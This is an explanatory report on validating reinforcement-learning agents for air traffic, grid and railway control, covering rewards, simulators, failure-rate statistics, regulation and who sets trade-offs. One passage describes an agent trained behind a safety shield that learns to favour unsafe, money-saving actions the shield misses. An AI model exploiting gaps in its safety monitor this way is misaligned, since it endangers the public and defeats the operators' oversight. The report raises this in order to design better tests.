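In the comments on safety, the assessor recorded no loss of separation for either agent. Both agents failed because trainees must also give instructions that keep aircraft separated even if no further instruction follows, for example by stopping a climb 1,000 feet below another aircraft until the way is clear. For Hawk, the assessor listed six failures to ensure separation in this way and one unsafe instruction.

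The aircraft reward examined earlier penalises only actual losses of separation, so these runs would have incurred no safety penalty. A designer could add the missing requirement by simulating, after each instruction, what would happen if the agent gave no more. The simulations would cover a range of climb rates and pilot delays, and the reward would penalise any predicted loss of separation.

Falcon received its one satisfactory grade because its developers had written the agreed conditions for handing aircraft to the next sector as a constraint, and Falcon met them every time. Carvell and colleagues now plan to write reward functions, train agents on them, and have experts judge the resulting behaviour. The engineers of ACAS X used a similar cycle to revise the system's penalties.

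Expert judgement is an imperfect standard, however, because experts only partly agree with one another. The team asked at least seven instructors to grade each of 19 runs by trainees and agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. That is far better than chance, but a reward fitted to one instructor's grades could still differ noticeably from another's judgement. A company that validates a reward therefore needs several judges, and should compare how well the reward agrees with them to how well they agree with one another.

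### From the simulator to the network

RL2Grid's largest grids have 118 substations and 186 lines. Marchesini and colleagues write that real transmission grids may have hundreds to thousands of buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. The TenneT data that El Manyari and colleagues used cover 1,338 lines, about seven times as many as RL2Grid's largest grids have.

The benchmark also simplifies the grid. Its demand and generation data are realistic but synthetic. It lets an agent connect any element to either busbar in a substation, whereas real substations restrict both the connections and the number of elements on each busbar. RL2Grid also gives agents a preselected list of actions. Marchesini and colleagues sampled topology actions, ranked them by how long the grid survived with each, and put the best ones in the easiest tasks. A company that copied this approach would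 have to recheck the list whenever its grid changed, because an action that ranked low before a new line opened might work best afterwards.

Failures in the benchmark are random, while a grid company checks the loss of each element in turn. If all 186 lines are equally likely to fail, it takes about 1,080 random outages on average before every line has failed. An N-1 check covers every line in the same state of the grid with 186 simulations. A random outage tests one line at one moment, perhaps on a mild night when the loss does no harm. Marchesini and colleagues recommend that future simulators check failures exhaustively or use an opponent designed to find the agent's weaknesses.

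Flatland is further from real operations. A Flatland train fits into one cell, while a real freight train can occupy several track sections and needs hundreds of metres to stop. The largest test by Castagna and colleagues had less than 1% as many trains as SBB runs in a day. Flatland also prevents collisions, so success there is no evidence that an agent would respect signalling without interlocking.

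Air traffic researchers have gone furthest in closing the gap between simulation and real operation. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes Bluebird's simulator of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages. It draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016 and a live data feed. In the simulator, aircraft of the same type climb at different rates, pilots can respond late, and the agent sees only a wind forecast, not the simulated wind that moves the aircraft. Without this variation, many machine-learning methods memorise the exact flight paths they were trained on and then do badly in real traffic.

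Carvell and colleagues checked the simulator by replaying instructions that trainees had given on NATS's training simulators. In the three exams, average errors were at most 0.26 nautical miles horizontally and 37 feet vertically. Between 92% and 100% of aircraft stayed within the tolerance of 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet, and the team inspected the others by hand. These results support using the simulator for the exams, but they only compare it with other simulators. The wider digital twin uses real flight records, but rare events such as radio failures remain future work.

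Limited computing time may also make an agent perform worse in a control room than in a simulator that waits for its answers. In an interview in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, NATS researcher Richard Cannon explains that one agent could keep up with the exam only after the team limited how far ahead it planned. It then struggled with long-term planning and failed.

### How many hours without a failure

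Suppose an agent runs for *T* hours without a serious failure. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none is $e^{-\lambda T}$. This probability falls to 5% when

$$\lambda T = \ln 20 \approx 3, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

At 95% confidence, the company can therefore claim a rate below 3/*T*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

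| Failure rate to support | Hours needed without a failure | Continuous running time of one system |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days |
| Below 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| Below 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years |
| Below 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 years |

The last row gives the limit for dangerous failures at SIL 4, the safety level planned for the German railway protection system described earlier. By the same rule, 90 minutes of Bluebird exams without a loss of separation is evidence only that the agent's rate is below two losses an hour.

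With one failure on record, the company needs about 47,000 hours instead of 30,000 to support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 hours. These hours apply only to one version of the agent under stable conditions. They no longer count directly if engineers retrain the policy or change its reward, or if the network gets a new power line or timetable.

Simulation shortens testing. Bluebird's digital twin can run up to 200 times faster than real time. At that speed, 3 million simulated hours would take 625 days on one computer or about six days on 100. But these tests only measure the failure rate in the simulator. If the simulator doesn't include radio failures, the tests provide no evidence about how the agent handles them, however long they run.

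No company can demonstrate the lowest failure rates just by running the agent, so the safety case must rest partly on separate protection. Suppose tests show that an agent proposes an unsafe action at most once in 100 hours, and that a shield misses at most 1 in 10,000 unsafe proposals. If the two kinds of error are independent, an unsafe action reaches the network at most once in a million hours. The tests require only about 300 hours of running the agent and 30,000 unsafe proposals for the shield.

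The weak point in this calculation is the assumption of independence. An agent that trains behind a shield earns reward only from actions the shield lets through. If some unsafe actions save money and the shield misses them, training will favour them. The 30,000 test proposals should therefore come from the trained agent, and engineers should check them with a different model from the one the shield uses.

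### AI4REALNET's test plan

AI4REALNET's evaluation protocol has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios. According to CORDIS, it is designed to measure technical performance and scalability, test robustness and safety, and find the best balance between AI and people. Separate programs disturb the simulated networks with failures and cyberattacks, and the researchers measure how well the system recovers. The project's *Evaluation and test protocols* describes two validation campaigns that are meant to produce all the results.

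This plan covers more than the survival scores common in grid research. Recovery after a disturbance gives some evidence of how an agent performs on a changed network, and the plan would also measure operators' workload, which most rewards omit. However, none of the three aims directly addresses whether the reward expresses what operators want. An agent could score well on efficiency and robustness but still rank two outcomes in the opposite order from a dispatcher.

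The project's periodic report for the year to September 2025, published on CORDIS, gives no scores for the 62 indicators. It says that an imitation agent trained on soft labels outperformed deep reinforcement learning, but the comparison has the weaknesses described in the previous section. Bessa planned software releases for March 2026, September 2026 and March 2027.

### What runs today

None of the European projects described so far lets a reinforcement-learning agent act by itself on a live network. TenneT's GridOptions uses optimisation to produce plans, which operators carry out. AINETUS, the open-source software that grew out of AI4REALNET, includes reinforcement-learning agents for topology changes and redispatch, but its host, the foundation LF Energy, lists it at the "sandbox" stage. According to the project's page, agents should be validated in Grid2Op before operational use, and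 there is a wide gap between what AI can offer and what operators can rely on in production. Bessa and the project's partners aim to narrow that gap.

In China, developers installed a prototype voltage-control agent in the control centre of the Jiangsu grid company, where it exchanged data with the operating software every five minutes. Their 2020 account reports numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid. Such studies can show that the agent's proposals would have improved voltages and reduced losses, but they aren't evidence that it ran the grid without an operator.

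The planned German AI traffic manager for railways was still a concept in 2025. The separate safety system would make an early trial less risky.

Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no air traffic control system in operation anywhere automates controllers' decisions. Existing tools predict flight paths and point out possible conflicts, but don't suggest what to do. The closest system, a Eurocontrol prototype called ARGOS, relies on hand-written methods and wasn't yet in operation. In March 2026, NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* still described Bluebird as research. NATS has used the digital-twin technology in practice, but to assess applicants for controller training, as it announced in January (NATS, 2026).

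Bluebird's next step towards live traffic is a shadow trial. According to Aerospace America, the agent will instruct digital copies of the aircraft over Britain, and researchers will compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty. This puts nobody at risk, but the comparison gets harder with every instruction. If the agent turns an aircraft that the controller leaves alone, the real aircraft can't show what would have happened after the turn, so the researchers have to rely on the simulator again.

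### SMART, the US congestion tool

The largest recent deployment of AI in air traffic management is advisory. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using a system called SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026 and announced on 10 November that it would extend the system to all 22 en route control centres. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, traffic and controller staffing, to predict congestion. It recommends schedules, routes and arrival order, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026).

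People check the recommendations at several points. In *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, Ryan (2026) explains that FAA specialists review the system's data and forward recommendations to the national command centre, which sends them to local facilities. Managers there decide whether to use them, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

The FAA credits SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights in its first 50 days, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day and about 30 hours of flying time saved in total. The figures don't include flights that did worse, or delays that a reroute caused elsewhere. Even if none of the 180 reroutes caused a problem, the rule of three would show only that the problem rate is probably below 1 in 60.

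In October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the rollout of SMART and explain its planned 90-day evaluation and the standard for expanding the system nationwide. If the evaluation began at launch, the FAA announced the expansion 40 days before the evaluation was due to end. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, House Democrats said in a second letter on 24 November that they had received no substantive proof that the FAA had validated the system before expanding it. They asked which data the FAA had used and what would happen if SMART failed. The FAA said it would reply to them directly.

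None of these accounts identifies SMART's algorithm or its objectives. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI", but that doesn't establish whether any part of it learned from a reward. An airline can see that the system saved fuel on some flights, but not how many minutes it would delay one carrier to save another ten.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats electricity differently from railways and aviation. It classifies AI systems used as safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk, with some exemptions. A safety component performs a safety function or endangers people or property if it fails. An agent that could cause a blackout probably qualifies. A tool that only suggests plans for an operator to check is harder to classify, because the Act exempts some systems that don't materially influence a decision.

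The same list includes road traffic but not rail or air traffic. The Act covers those mainly by amending the EU's rail interoperability and aviation safety laws. The amendments require the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components. Until such rules exist, an air traffic agent is subject to the usual approval process for air traffic systems and few AI-specific requirements.

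The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on listed high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A grid company planning a deployment should check the consolidated text for the date that currently applies.

The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to record what the system is designed to optimise for and the relevance of its different parameters. For a reinforcement-learning agent, this would naturally mean the reward and its weights. But the Act doesn't mention rewards, so a provider might try to satisfy it with a sentence such as "the system minimises congestion and cost".

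A one-sentence description of the reward would hide important design choices and their effects. For example, RL2Grid's reward can make it worthwhile for an agent to risk a blackout to avoid one heavily penalized step. To reveal this, the documentation would need to include the complete reward formula with its units, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode, and the level of risk at which the agent prefers the dangerous option.

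Other rules are less specific about AI:

| Rules | What they cover | Must the developer document the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI safety components in electricity supply | Probably, as part of what the system optimises |
| EU grid operation regulation of 2017 | Operating limits and N-1 security, whatever software a company uses | No |
| 2024 machine-learning guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency | Systems that assist people or work in a team with them, built with supervised or unsupervised learning | No, because it leaves reinforcement learning for later |
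| Reliability standards from NERC, which sets rules for the North American grid | Operating limits, certified operators, and an assessment of the grid at least every 30 minutes | No |

EASA's guidance is voluntary, while the NERC standards are mandatory in the United States. Under both the NERC standards and the EU grid regulation, compliance depends mainly on how a company operates its grid, so it can't excuse an overload by pointing to a well-documented reward. But an inspector who looks only at operating limits won't notice if an agent that meets them all shifts costs from one group of customers to another.

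### Who sets the trade-offs

Suppose a branch-line train with 20 passengers and an intercity train with 400 reach the same junction every working morning. Holding the branch train delays its passengers by 8 minutes each, and letting it go first delays the intercity passengers by 1 minute each. An agent that minimises total passenger delay holds the branch train every time, because 160 passenger-minutes are fewer than 400. Over 250 working days, each branch-line commuter loses about 33 hours and each intercity commuter saves about 4.

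Holding the branch train does reduce total delay. But whether 20 people should bear that much delay for the benefit of 400 is a political question, and a programmer who writes "minimise total delay" has already decided it. A railway could instead add a constraint that no line's average delay at the junction may exceed 3 minutes. The agent could then hold the branch train on about three days in eight. The public authority that pays for the branch service has a better claim to set that limit than the software developer.

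Companies need similar protection from one another. A railway that owns both tracks and trains could favour its own trains with a small change to one reward weight, and its competitors would notice only that their delays had grown. In OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), FAA administrator Bryan Bedford argues that fairly small adjustments to schedules and routes can prevent congestion. Even a small adjustment has to affect one airline's flight rather than another's. EU electricity market law already requires grid companies to choose plants for redispatch by objective, transparent and non-discriminatory criteria. There may be a good physical reason for an agent to always curtail the same wind farm, but the grid company must be able to state it.

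Publishing the exact reward weights could help a power company work out when the grid operator will pay it to change its output. Lepird had a weaker reason for withholding the names of the ACAS X performance measures, which was to spare the sponsor public criticism. A company can often avoid the problem by instead publishing what the weights imply, for example that it treats a missed connection like ten minutes of delay, or by showing how delays are distributed across regions and operators.

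The AI Act does little to make such choices public. The technical documentation it requires goes to authorities, not the public, and providers register high-risk systems for critical infrastructure at national level instead of in the public part of the EU database. The Act also exempts these systems from the fundamental-rights assessment that it requires of public bodies for most other listed high-risk uses. A regulator could still use its own powers to demand the reward weights.

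Operators also need some freedom to change the agreed weights, as supervisors would have on the highly automated railways that Mussi and colleagues describe. A supervisor may know about a football match that is missing from the timetable data. But if each shift can change the priority of freight, the authority that approved the original weights no longer controls the trade-off. The company could limit how far supervisors may adjust each weight, and record every change with a reason.

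Bessa writes that humans remain accountable when AI supports their decisions. An operator with five minutes to act can answer for accepting a bad plan, but hardly for a reward weight that a committee approved two years earlier. If the company keeps each version of the reward, the name of whoever approved it and the options the operator saw, investigators can later tell whether the weight was wrong, the agent had learned badly, or the operator had overlooked a warning.
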